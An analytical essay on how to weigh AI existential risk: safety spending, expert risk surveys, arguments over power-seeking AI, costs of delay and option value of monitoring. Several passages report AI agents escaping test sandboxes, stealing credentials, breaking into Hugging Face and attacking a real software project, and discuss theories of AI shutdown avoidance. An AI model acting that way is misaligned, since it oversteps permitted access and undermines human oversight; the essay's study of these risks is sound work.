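Estimates of spending are rough. The fullest tally is Stephen McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, which covers work on risks from advanced AI but not research on fairness, privacy or jobs. It puts grants in 2024 at about $111 million, of which $63.6 million came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. An older estimate in the same tally adds $32 million a year (range $19 million to $54 million) for safety teams inside four AI companies. This estimate is probably too low, since the companies spend a great deal on computing. Universities also do related research whose cost is hard to estimate.

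The two figures come to about $143 million a year. Set beside Jones's, this is tiny. In slides from August 2025, he called a third of 1 percent of GDP, or about $100 billion a year, straightforward to justify. He later told Stanford's business school that the right amount was at least 1 percent, which Gilson (2026) converts to more than $310 billion a year and contrasts with current spending. That is over 2,000 times the tally for 2024. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post written with the help of AI, drew the natural conclusion in its title. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.)

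Shulman and Thornley's figure for AI, $10 billion over a decade, is much closer to actual spending. It averages $1 billion a year, about seven times the 2024 total.

Spending has also risen since then, though nobody seems to have published a complete total for 2026. Coefficient Giving made a single grant of $36 million to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that owns part of OpenAI, promised at least $1 billion for 2026 (Observer, 2026, *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health*). Only part of that money is for safety, under a programme called "AI resilience", because the rest goes to areas such as medical research, jobs and community projects. Some of the safety money is for protecting young users and preparing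 for natural epidemics.

Much more money may follow. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public, and Anthropic has since done so. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5 percent of its shares and that its seven founders say they will give away 80 percent of theirs. Donors may spend most of this money on other causes. The money would also make the people who scrutinise AI companies dependent on those companies' share prices, as Stan points out.

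#### Why the gap does not settle the next dollar

A gap between ideal and actual total spending is weak evidence about what to do with the next dollar. Jones had to assume how effective spending is to calculate the ideal total, so the size of the gap can't show that spending is effective. In a third of his runs, where the risk is very low or spending hardly works, the ideal total is zero and there is no gap.

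The two totals also measure different things. Jones counts lost economic activity as spending in his Covid-19 example, and his ideas for reducing AI risk include slowing down and concentrating on narrow systems, such as medical ones. If a country delayed a profitable model by six months for safety reasons, the lost output would count towards his total but would not appear in a tally of grants. Closing some of the gap might therefore require restraint instead of more research.

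Nobody has a list of projects worth $310 billion a year, and there are too few trained researchers to carry them out. A sudden, large increase in spending could raise salaries, support weak projects or draw people away from more useful work. One commenter on McAleese's tally thinks some safety research, including *interpretability* (the study of what goes on inside a model), may increase the danger by making AI easier to steer and so more useful. If that were right, *f* would be negative for such work, and a larger budget for it would do more harm.

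Low spending on a risk is some reason to look for good projects there. Funders usually choose the best projects first, so a field that has received little money is more likely to have good ones left. Shulman and Thornley rely on this when they say that governments have plenty of "low-hanging fruit" to pick. But each project still has to justify its own cost. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, a $10 million grant is worth making if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about one in 65 million, a change too small for any experiment to detect.

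In practice, funders have to judge grants by near-term results, such as whether a method detects a model that is hiding something or whether a company changes its plans after a test. For example, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside organisations to investigate. That is better evidence for Redwood's grant than any estimate of how much the world should spend on these risks.

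## Whether the probabilities can bear the argument

Jones set the risk at 1 percent in his main calculation, and Shulman and Thornley started from Ord's figure of 10 percent over a century. Both figures are judgments. If the true risk from AI were one in a million per decade, eliminating it would not be worth the $10 billion that Shulman and Thornley would spend on it.

### The spread of estimates

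In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 1,321 respondents gave a probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5 percent, but the mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very high numbers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 percent of the answers ran from zero to 70 percent. Other respondents gave a probability that the same outcome would happen because people could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10 percent. This narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so the wording seems to have affected the answers.

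In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median probability of extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, according to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024). In May and June 2026 the institute asked a panel of experts about a broader event, a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives one median for slow progress up to 2030 and another for rapid progress.

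| Group | Year | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| AI experts | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, if progress is slow | 2026 | More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, if progress is rapid | 2026 | More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | 10% |

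The slow scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, already looks doubtful. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The same panel thought smaller disasters much more likely, with a median estimate of 62 percent that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage.

Individual estimates differ far more than the medians do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates ranging from below 0.01 percent for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9 percent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Hinton says 10 to 20 percent. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent covers only the next decade. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) adds 25 percent from Amodei, but for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. According to *Will AI kill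 us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts extinction at about 50 percent without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Because these estimates cover different outcomes, time spans and conditions, they can only roughly rank these people from calm to alarmed.

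The answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question as the 2023 survey to people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. Their median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 percent. By contrast, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers in the summer of 2024 and found that only 3 percent named existential risk as their greatest worry. That result is compatible with the 5 percent median, though sceptics often treat it as a rebuttal. Someone can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry more about criminals using AI, which seems much more likely.

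Kauk also put the 2023 question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Kauk doesn't regard these answers as independent judgments, since the models were probably trained on published polls of experts. Someone who consults several chatbots will therefore find more agreement than human experts have ever reached.

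### Why the experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines the beliefs behind experts' estimates of "P(doom)", slang for the probability a person gives to an AI catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. Two-thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

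Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the second see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The sample leaned slightly towards the second view. 51 percent expected such drives, and 35 percent agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. A larger majority, 77 percent, agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

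Many respondents did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21 percent knew the concept fairly well or better, and 63 percent had at most heard of it. Fifty-eight percent had at most heard of *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew that concept, 15 percent thought people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

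Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with it, but the data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. Scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, because people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. When Field gave each respondent one of four short texts, three of them warnings about dangerous technology, opinions hardly changed.

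The Forecasting Research Institute later brought concerned and sceptical forecasters together to argue at greater length, but still neither group moved substantially towards the other. Their estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100 were about 20 percentage points apart. The institute expected that resolving one of the best short-term points of dispute it could find would close that gap by only about one point. Yet the two groups were fairly close about the next thousand years, with sceptics giving a 30 percent chance and concerned forecasters a 40 percent chance that AI would do humanity severe harm, such as a major fall in population. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon such harm might happen.

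### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on these estimates. They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise. But a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and Narayanan and Kapoor think none of the few ways a forecaster can justify a probability works here.

One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, called a *reference class*. Extinction caused by AI has no such class. People have tried using the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, but neither reveals much about whether anyone can build a superintelligence or control it. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, considers using deaths that AI has already caused. Extrapolating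 from those deaths would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but the estimate would reflect today's technology rather than the systems people fear.

Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from a tested theory. Astronomers have never seen a civilisation-ending asteroid strike the Earth, but they have seen thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. AI risk depends on inventions, companies and governments, and nobody has an equivalent theory for these.

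Forecasters' track records could also be a reason to trust them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to extinction, and that a track record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never reports less than 1 percent. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be confident that the forecaster who always reports the true probability would score better.

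Those enormous figures depend on the two forecasters answering different questions, so that luck in which questions each gets outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, the first figure falls to about 100,000, or to about 1,000 if every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1 percent. Exposing a gross exaggeration takes even fewer questions. A forecaster who gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 separate events would have only a 5 percent chance of seeing none of them happen if the forecasts were right. So people can test whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks in general. But the test questions would have to concern ordinary rare events, so the problem of applying the result to extinction remains.

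The rest of the criticism is strong. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and those who fear it are more likely to forecast its risks. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubts that most people who answer such surveys analyze the risks carefully. Grace and her colleagues acknowledge that experts can be poor forecasters, and cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. Estimates were far lower when the question included examples of other unlikely events.

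Even a well-meant estimate can mislead other people. Axios observes that inside an AI company, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders take it to mean a risk they would never accept from an aircraft. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complains that the public mistakes Hubinger's figure for an expert measurement. People can also misread such numbers as reassuring. Lina Khan, as head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her estimate was only 15 percent.

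### Refusing to estimate is also a decision

A government that distrusts every estimate still has to act or not act. The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that people have to work with rough and contested probabilities whenever "doing nothing" is one of the options.

Suppose a precaution costs as much as saving 100 lives in some other way, and would cut the risk of a disaster that kills a million people by a tenth. It is worth buying if the disaster's probability is above 0.1 percent, the point at which it would save an expected 100 lives (0.1% × 1,000,000 × 10%). A minister who rejects it because nobody knows the probability makes the same decision as one who is sure the probability is below 0.1 percent.

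Buying the precaution is also a bet, in this case that the probability is above 0.1 percent, so this reply favours neither choice. But it makes the minister's problem easier, because an adviser who can't choose between 2 and 20 percent can still say that the risk is above 0.1 percent. Precision matters more for expensive measures. In Jones's model with every year's cost included, a 5 percent risk justifies a large budget but a 1 percent risk justifies none, and experts' estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

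Narayanan and Kapoor also make judgments of this kind. They advise governments to reject restrictions on AI development, partly because they think restrictions would probably increase existential risk. One reader commented under their essay that people who can't estimate a risk can't be confident about what raises it. The same reader accepted their advice to prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but added, reasonably it seems, that the policies should also help if the risk is high.

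Another reader noticed that few estimates specify which precautions they assume. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course for the Earth and everyone was certain of deflecting it, the chance of disaster would be near zero, but the deflection would still be necessary. Similarly, one researcher may estimate 2 percent because the danger seems slight, and another may give the same figure because they think people will probably work hard to prevent it. The *p* in *p* × *L* × *f* is the risk before any extra effort, and the surveys did not ask for that.

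### Pascal's mugging

The expected-loss rule becomes unreliable when probabilities are extremely small. In a thought experiment called *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger asks you for $10 and threatens to use magic to kill 10²⁰ people in another universe if you refuse. You think there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is telling the truth. The expected loss is then 10²⁰ × 10⁻¹² = 100 million deaths, so under the rule you should pay. If you decide the probability is lower, he can claim more victims. Anyone who always followed the rule would have to obey whoever made the largest threat.

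Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar danger in arguments that count all the people who might ever live. But a 1 or 10 percent risk of killing everyone is an ordinary large risk. With 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is 80 million or 800 million deaths, even without counting future people. The mugging depends on counting astronomical numbers of future people. If only living people count, a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing all 8 billion has an expected loss of 0.008 deaths, which nobody would pay much to avoid.

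Some of the people who fear AI most reject arguments from tiny probabilities. Yudkowsky, who named the problem in 2007, has argued against choosing large projects by multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous payoff. His case for worrying about AI doesn't need that kind of argument, since *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts his estimate of the risk above 95 percent. Price also replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. They are, but this won't satisfy someone who thinks the claimed figures are guesses and the real one might be one in a billion.

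The probabilities are also tiny for a single project, such as the $10 million grant that need only lower the chance of catastrophe by one in 65 million. This is not a Pascal's mugging as long as the overall risk is substantial, because many such grants together would remove a noticeable part of it. Vaccinating many people can likewise stop an epidemic, even though any one dose is very unlikely to do so.

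### Big bang, low bar

Price's rule, "big bang, low bar", is that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. Weaker evidence is therefore enough to justify taking a graver risk seriously. Institutions already set burdens of proof this way. An emergency room treats many healthy people as possible heart-attack patients, because missing a heart attack is much worse than a false alarm. A criminal court accepts that some guilty people will go free so that fewer innocent people go to prison.

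His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers warned that freezing weather could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail. NASA officials were indignant, the engineers' managers overruled them, and all seven crew members died. NASA's management had put the risk of catastrophic failure at one in 100,000, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about one in 100. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers' rough estimate was far more accurate. But they knew the shuttle in detail, and nobody has that kind of knowledge about a superintelligence.

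Price suggests commercial aviation as a crude guide to how much risk from AI would be acceptable. Aviation has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent is 38,000 times that rate.

Applied without limits, the rule would justify attention to every catastrophe anyone can imagine. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether readers would take them seriously if they announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years. The rule can also support opposite policies, since slowing AI down to avoid one catastrophe might allow another by delaying the medicine that would have stopped a deadly pandemic. Price accepts that the objection is reasonable and says any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern.

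Expertise helps limit which risks to take seriously, but it isn't enough on its own. Hinton, Bengio and Russell know far more about AI than almost anyone, which is a good reason to listen to them about what AI systems may become able to do, but other leading researchers disagree with them. A second possible limit is to require a plausible mechanism. People who worry about AI can describe the steps by which it might cause a disaster, so that others can look for the weakest one. This requirement rules out the magical mugger, but a good storyteller can meet it easily, and each added step makes a story less probable even as the detail makes it more convincing.

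Observed precursors are harder to invent than probabilities. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* describes three incidents, which Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had turned off the usual safeguards for the tests, and the environments were badly configured. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* describes a controlled experiment in which a model that had been able to exploit flaws in its rewards during training broke out of a simulated sandbox, stole credentials and attacked infrastructure to complete its task. Such incidents can't be used to estimate the frequency of extinction, as small asteroids can be used to estimate the frequency of large ones, but they do distinguish the risk from AI from that of an alien invasion, which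 has no precursors.

By these tests, the danger from AGI deserves investigation, but a low bar can't justify more than that without some idea of the downsides. Price puts the burden of proof on people who would dismiss the danger, while Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who would restrict AI because of it. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because refusing to investigate a risk and restricting what people may build are different decisions, and mistakes in them have different consequences.

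### Would a capable AI seek power?

Many high estimates rest on the argument that a capable AI would seek power over people, because power is useful for almost any goal. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided this argument into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
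| People can afford to build powerful AI agents | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has lost all power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

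In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad attacks the support for the third and fourth steps. He grants that power would help an AI reach many goals. But it doesn't follow that an AI would pursue power, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals too, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned without being dangerous. The argument works only if AI agents care so little about people that they would accept the loss of all human control to gain power.

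Thorstad thinks examples of AI systems with faulty goals don't establish that. A system trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys for their own sake, but the system was very simple. Russell imagines a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer quickly. When Thorstad proposed this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already far from the best available, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

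Thorstad then turns to a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which seems to offer a proof. Suppose a robot can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If four different values are assigned to these outcomes at random, the robot must stay on to reach the best one three times out of four. Most sets of goals therefore favour keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Thorstad answers that training does not assign values at random. A person who helps an old woman across the road could not easily have ended up preferring to rob her, however many ways there are to harm her. He also imagines adding a large "Dreamland" of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which an agent can never leave. By the same reasoning, most agents would go there and stay. Either developers can therefore easily prevent the danger by adding a Dreamland, or agents don't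 choose by counting options and the theorem predicts little about them.

A reader persuaded by this to lower Carlsmith's fourth step from 65 to 10 percent would get an overall risk of 0.8 percent. Progress since 2021 supports a higher estimate. Raising the first step to 95 percent and leaving Carlsmith's other figures unchanged gives 7.5 percent.

The main reply to Thorstad is that an AI can understand what people value without acting on it. GPT-4o's answer is evidence of understanding. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against a real software project. When the institute replayed the scenario and asked the model separately about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful. Yet telling it that the target was a real person did not lower the rate of attacks. A second reply is that Carlsmith's fourth step requires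 only that some misaligned agents seek power, whereas Thorstad asks for an argument that a wide range of agents would. With millions of copies running, a rare fault could be enough to meet Carlsmith's requirement.

Thorstad can fairly answer that none of these systems tried to take permanent control, and that a few rogue agents would face opposition from people and other AI systems. His criticism should lower the risk estimates of people who assumed that almost any capable agent would want control. It is a much weaker objection to those who fear a few badly trained systems, and it doesn't apply to those who mainly fear people using AI to seize power.

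## What precaution costs and which measures suit an uncertain date

Governments can investigate AGI fairly cheaply by paying for research, testing new models and making companies report accidents. Delaying AI or banning it could cost far more. Shulman and Thornley would spend about $1 billion a year on AI safety and governance. If AI were about to raise American growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, a one-year delay would cost about $2.5 trillion in the first year alone. Someone can therefore accept one estimate of the danger and support the research but not the delay. (Even the research competes with present harms for staff and officials' time.)

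### Lives that a delay could cost

The case against restraint probably rests more on lost lives than on lost income. Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that about 170,000 people die every day, which comes to 62 million a year. If advanced AI could prevent even a tenth of these deaths, a one-year delay would mean about 6 million preventable deaths, nearly as many as were recorded from Covid-19.

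That sum holds only if delaying AI by a year delays medicine by a year. It may not, because new drugs also have to pass clinical trials, which Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe as a bottleneck that faster drug discovery would not remove. A restriction could also exempt specialised medical systems. But some treatments would still arrive later, which would harm people who are already ill.

An article in Persuasion opposing a treaty to ban superintelligence argues that an AI able to design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against it. The article describes runaway superintelligence as a fantasy but calls for independent experts to monitor, test and approve the most powerful systems.

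Rules much weaker than a ban can also slow useful work. The economist Joshua Gans (2024) cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting on implants fell by 35 percent after a potential extension of product liability law. Patents are only a rough measure of useful inventions, but a fall that large is still evidence of a slowdown.

### The risk a society might accept

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for AI's benefits. (His later model of safety spending takes AI's development for granted.) He supposes that AI would raise growth in consumption from 2 to 10 percent a year. He calls that extraordinarily fast, and chose it to give AI the benefit of the doubt. In exchange, there is a single chance, δ, that everyone dies as soon as people start using it. They should go ahead if

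*U*(without AI) < (1 − δ) × *U*(with AI),

where *U* adds up everyone's satisfaction over time and gives later years less weight.

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption adds less satisfaction as people get richer, which economists describe with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, but if γ is 2, satisfaction has a ceiling. Jones values a year of an average American's life at six times a year's consumption. With γ at 2, that means the American is already at six-sevenths of the ceiling, and even infinite wealth would add only a sixth to their current satisfaction.

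The highest risk worth accepting is as follows.

| γ | AI only raises growth | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Lower mortality raises these figures because the value of extra years of life does not hit the ceiling that limits the value of extra consumption. Jones assumes that the death rate falls from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The gain from better medicine and the loss from extinction can both be measured in years of life.

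The results are very sensitive to the inputs. In a simpler version, the danger grows with each year of use. With γ at 1 and a risk of 1 percent a year, people should run the AI for 40 years, which would multiply their consumption by 55 and carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the risk is 2 percent a year, they should never run it.

Jones does not recommend a 29 percent gamble. He notes that many people would find a 10 percent chance of extinction worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, though his model treats them as equal. The model also leaves out safety work, and he says it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further.

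That last omission matters because 29 percent is the limit for someone choosing between AI now and no AI ever. Solving the same equations for a temporary delay gives much lower limits. With γ at 2 and the death rate halved, a ten-year delay that removed the whole risk would be worthwhile if the risk were above about 6 percent. If the delay only halved the risk, the limit would be about 10 percent. To be worthwhile, a one-year delay would have to cut a risk of 5 or 10 percent by only about half a percentage point. Tom Houlden extended Jones's model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*. He corrected an error in his code in 2025 and also found cases in which some pause is best.

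### Bostrom's risky operation

Critics often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks it is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition, because everyone now alive will otherwise die of something else. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence, he supposes, would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when

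(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97 percent.

This arithmetic is correct but a poor guide for most people, since it makes a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years slightly better than a certain 40. Bostrom himself says that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them at once. If AI medicine added only 20 years to a life, the limit would be 33 percent. If people discount future years at 3 percent a year, the limit is about 44 percent even with the full 1,400 years.

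His main question is how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give these answers with a 3 percent discount rate:

| Risk at the start | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7.5 months |
| 20% | No delay | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
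| 80% | 75.8 years | 15.8 years | 4.6 years |

Fast research makes a long wait unnecessary, and waiting for slow research achieves little unless the initial risk is very high.

Bostrom suggests reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it. Researchers would by then have the actual system to study, so a month's delay should reduce the risk more than a month's delay today. They would also leave the launch date open, launching sooner if the system kept passing its tests and waiting if it kept failing.

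The plan to study a finished superintelligence before launching it requires the system to stay harmless until launch. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so the months of study might be among the most dangerous.

The analysis also counts only people who are alive today. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays could be best if future generations count and the delay makes extinction less likely. He apparently also wrote, in a reply to readers under the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that he would not argue for the narrower view as the correct one. So the paper is a good answer to people who think any risk of extinction must rule out AI, but it doesn't establish that haste is best overall.

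He lists 14 ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might refuse a later one that would do more good. Development might move to less careful countries or into military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when it ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He more or less admits that he doesn't show how likely any of these are, but anyone proposing a pause should have an answer to them.

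### Learning before it is too late to turn back

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reach nearly the opposite conclusion about how quickly a new technology should spread through an economy when it may turn out to have very harmful uses. If those harms occurred, some industries would be unable to give the technology up. Their example is chatbots in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after everyone could see that pupils were learning less.

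In their model, each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one will ever happen. Their numerical example starts with a 20 percent chance of an eventual disaster, which would take 20 years to appear on average. By Bayes' rule, the chance falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without one and to about 3 percent after 40. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology first where it could do the least damage, and to speed up adoption as confidence in its safety grows.

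They assume that half the industries using it would be stuck with it after a disaster, and that the damage would be one to five times an industry's output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, compared with 2 percent for the old one. If it improves by 3.8 percent a year, adoption should take almost 60. Faster progress justifies slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, while a few years' delay costs little beside a very prosperous future. (The result reverses in industries where the damage would be smaller than the benefits.)

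Companies left to themselves would adopt AI too soon, because they would not bear all the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government could improve matters by keeping AI out of the most dangerous uses until a set date and allowing the rest.

Several of the model's inputs are illustrative, so the 40-year figure is not a recommendation for AI. The model also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed however few industries use the technology. If they learn mostly by using it, as they do with a lot of software, slow adoption also slows learning. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this and leave it to later work.

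A bigger difficulty for anyone worried about AGI is that Kapoor and his co-authors model the use of AI but not its development. They expect hospitals and banks to adopt AI slowly anyway, but slow adoption would do nothing to contain a dangerous system inside the company that built it.

### Option value in numbers

*Option value* is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that some danger from AI is real, and that if it is, it will do $1 trillion of damage. A restriction costing $60 billion would prevent all of the damage. A government can impose the restriction now or wait until a second period, when everyone learns whether the danger is real.

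| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never restrict | $100 billion |
| Restrict now | $60 billion |
| Wait, if the warning always comes in time | $6 billion |
| Wait, if the warning comes too late 20% of the time | $24.8 billion |
| Wait, if the warning comes too late 80% of the time | $81.2 billion |

With a reliable warning, the government pays $60 billion only in the one case in ten where the danger is real. The expected cost is $6 billion, so the option to wait is worth $54 billion. With an unreliable warning, the full damage sometimes occurs before the government acts. In the last row, the expected cost is 10% × (20% × $60 billion + 80% × $1,000 billion). Waiting beats restricting now as long as the chance of a late warning is below about 57 percent.

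If $5 billion of monitoring cut that chance from 80 to 20 percent, monitoring and waiting would cost $29.8 billion in all, about half as much as restricting now. This is the best argument for cheap measures such as monitoring, and even someone who thinks the danger is probably imaginary can accept it.

The argument for waiting weakens as the harm grows. If the damage were $10 trillion, waiting would be better only if the chance of a late warning were below about 5 percent. For extinction the limit would be far lower, provided the restriction would really prevent it. If the restriction might fail, or might be impossible to repeal once the danger had proved imaginary, restricting now looks worse than it does in the table.

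### Finding out more

Gathering information is the most obvious precaution when nobody knows when artificial general intelligence will arrive. Kapoor and colleagues plan to test regularly whether AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research, partly to get early warning of self-improvement. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

Such tests appeal to people who otherwise disagree about AI. Kapoor et al. (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, brought together people who expect superintelligence soon and people who expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. They discuss measures including independent audits, government capacity to track AI, and a ban on letting AI improve itself without monitoring.

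If the danger never comes, testing AI will have used some money and researchers' time, and it will have taught us more about what AI can do, which employers and schools also need to know. If the danger comes early, the test results will protect people only if somebody can act on them. But testing makes a late warning less likely, and it trains people who could help in an emergency.

### Warning signs and what they should trigger

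In 2020 Etzioni suggested several developments that could give early warning of AGI, as canaries once warned miners of gas. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post from the time, lists AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test such as Winograd schemas. A Winograd schema is a sentence like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", in which it takes common sense to tell what "it" refers to.

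Most of these canaries now look unwell:

- Winograd schemas went first. A reply to Etzioni, *Response to Oren Etzioni’s “How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization”*, noted that AI's accuracy had just risen from 63 to 71 percent, against about 92 percent for people. Language models have since caught up.
- Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, and Kapoor and colleagues describe self-driving cars as safer than human drivers, though none can yet drive everywhere.
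- Microsoft AI reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) that its diagnostic system solved 83 percent of very hard simulated cases, while physicians with reference materials solved 36 percent. It does not treat patients by itself.
- AI agents now design and run experiments on AI, but people still set most of the direction.

Etzioni expected that when one of his "canaries", or warning signs, appeared, there would still be plenty of time to design off-switches and decide what AI must not do. He may still be right, but nobody had agreed what should happen when a sign appeared, so each one set off an argument about whether it counted. *Artificial Canaries* by Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) offers a more systematic way to choose warning signs and use them in democratic decisions.

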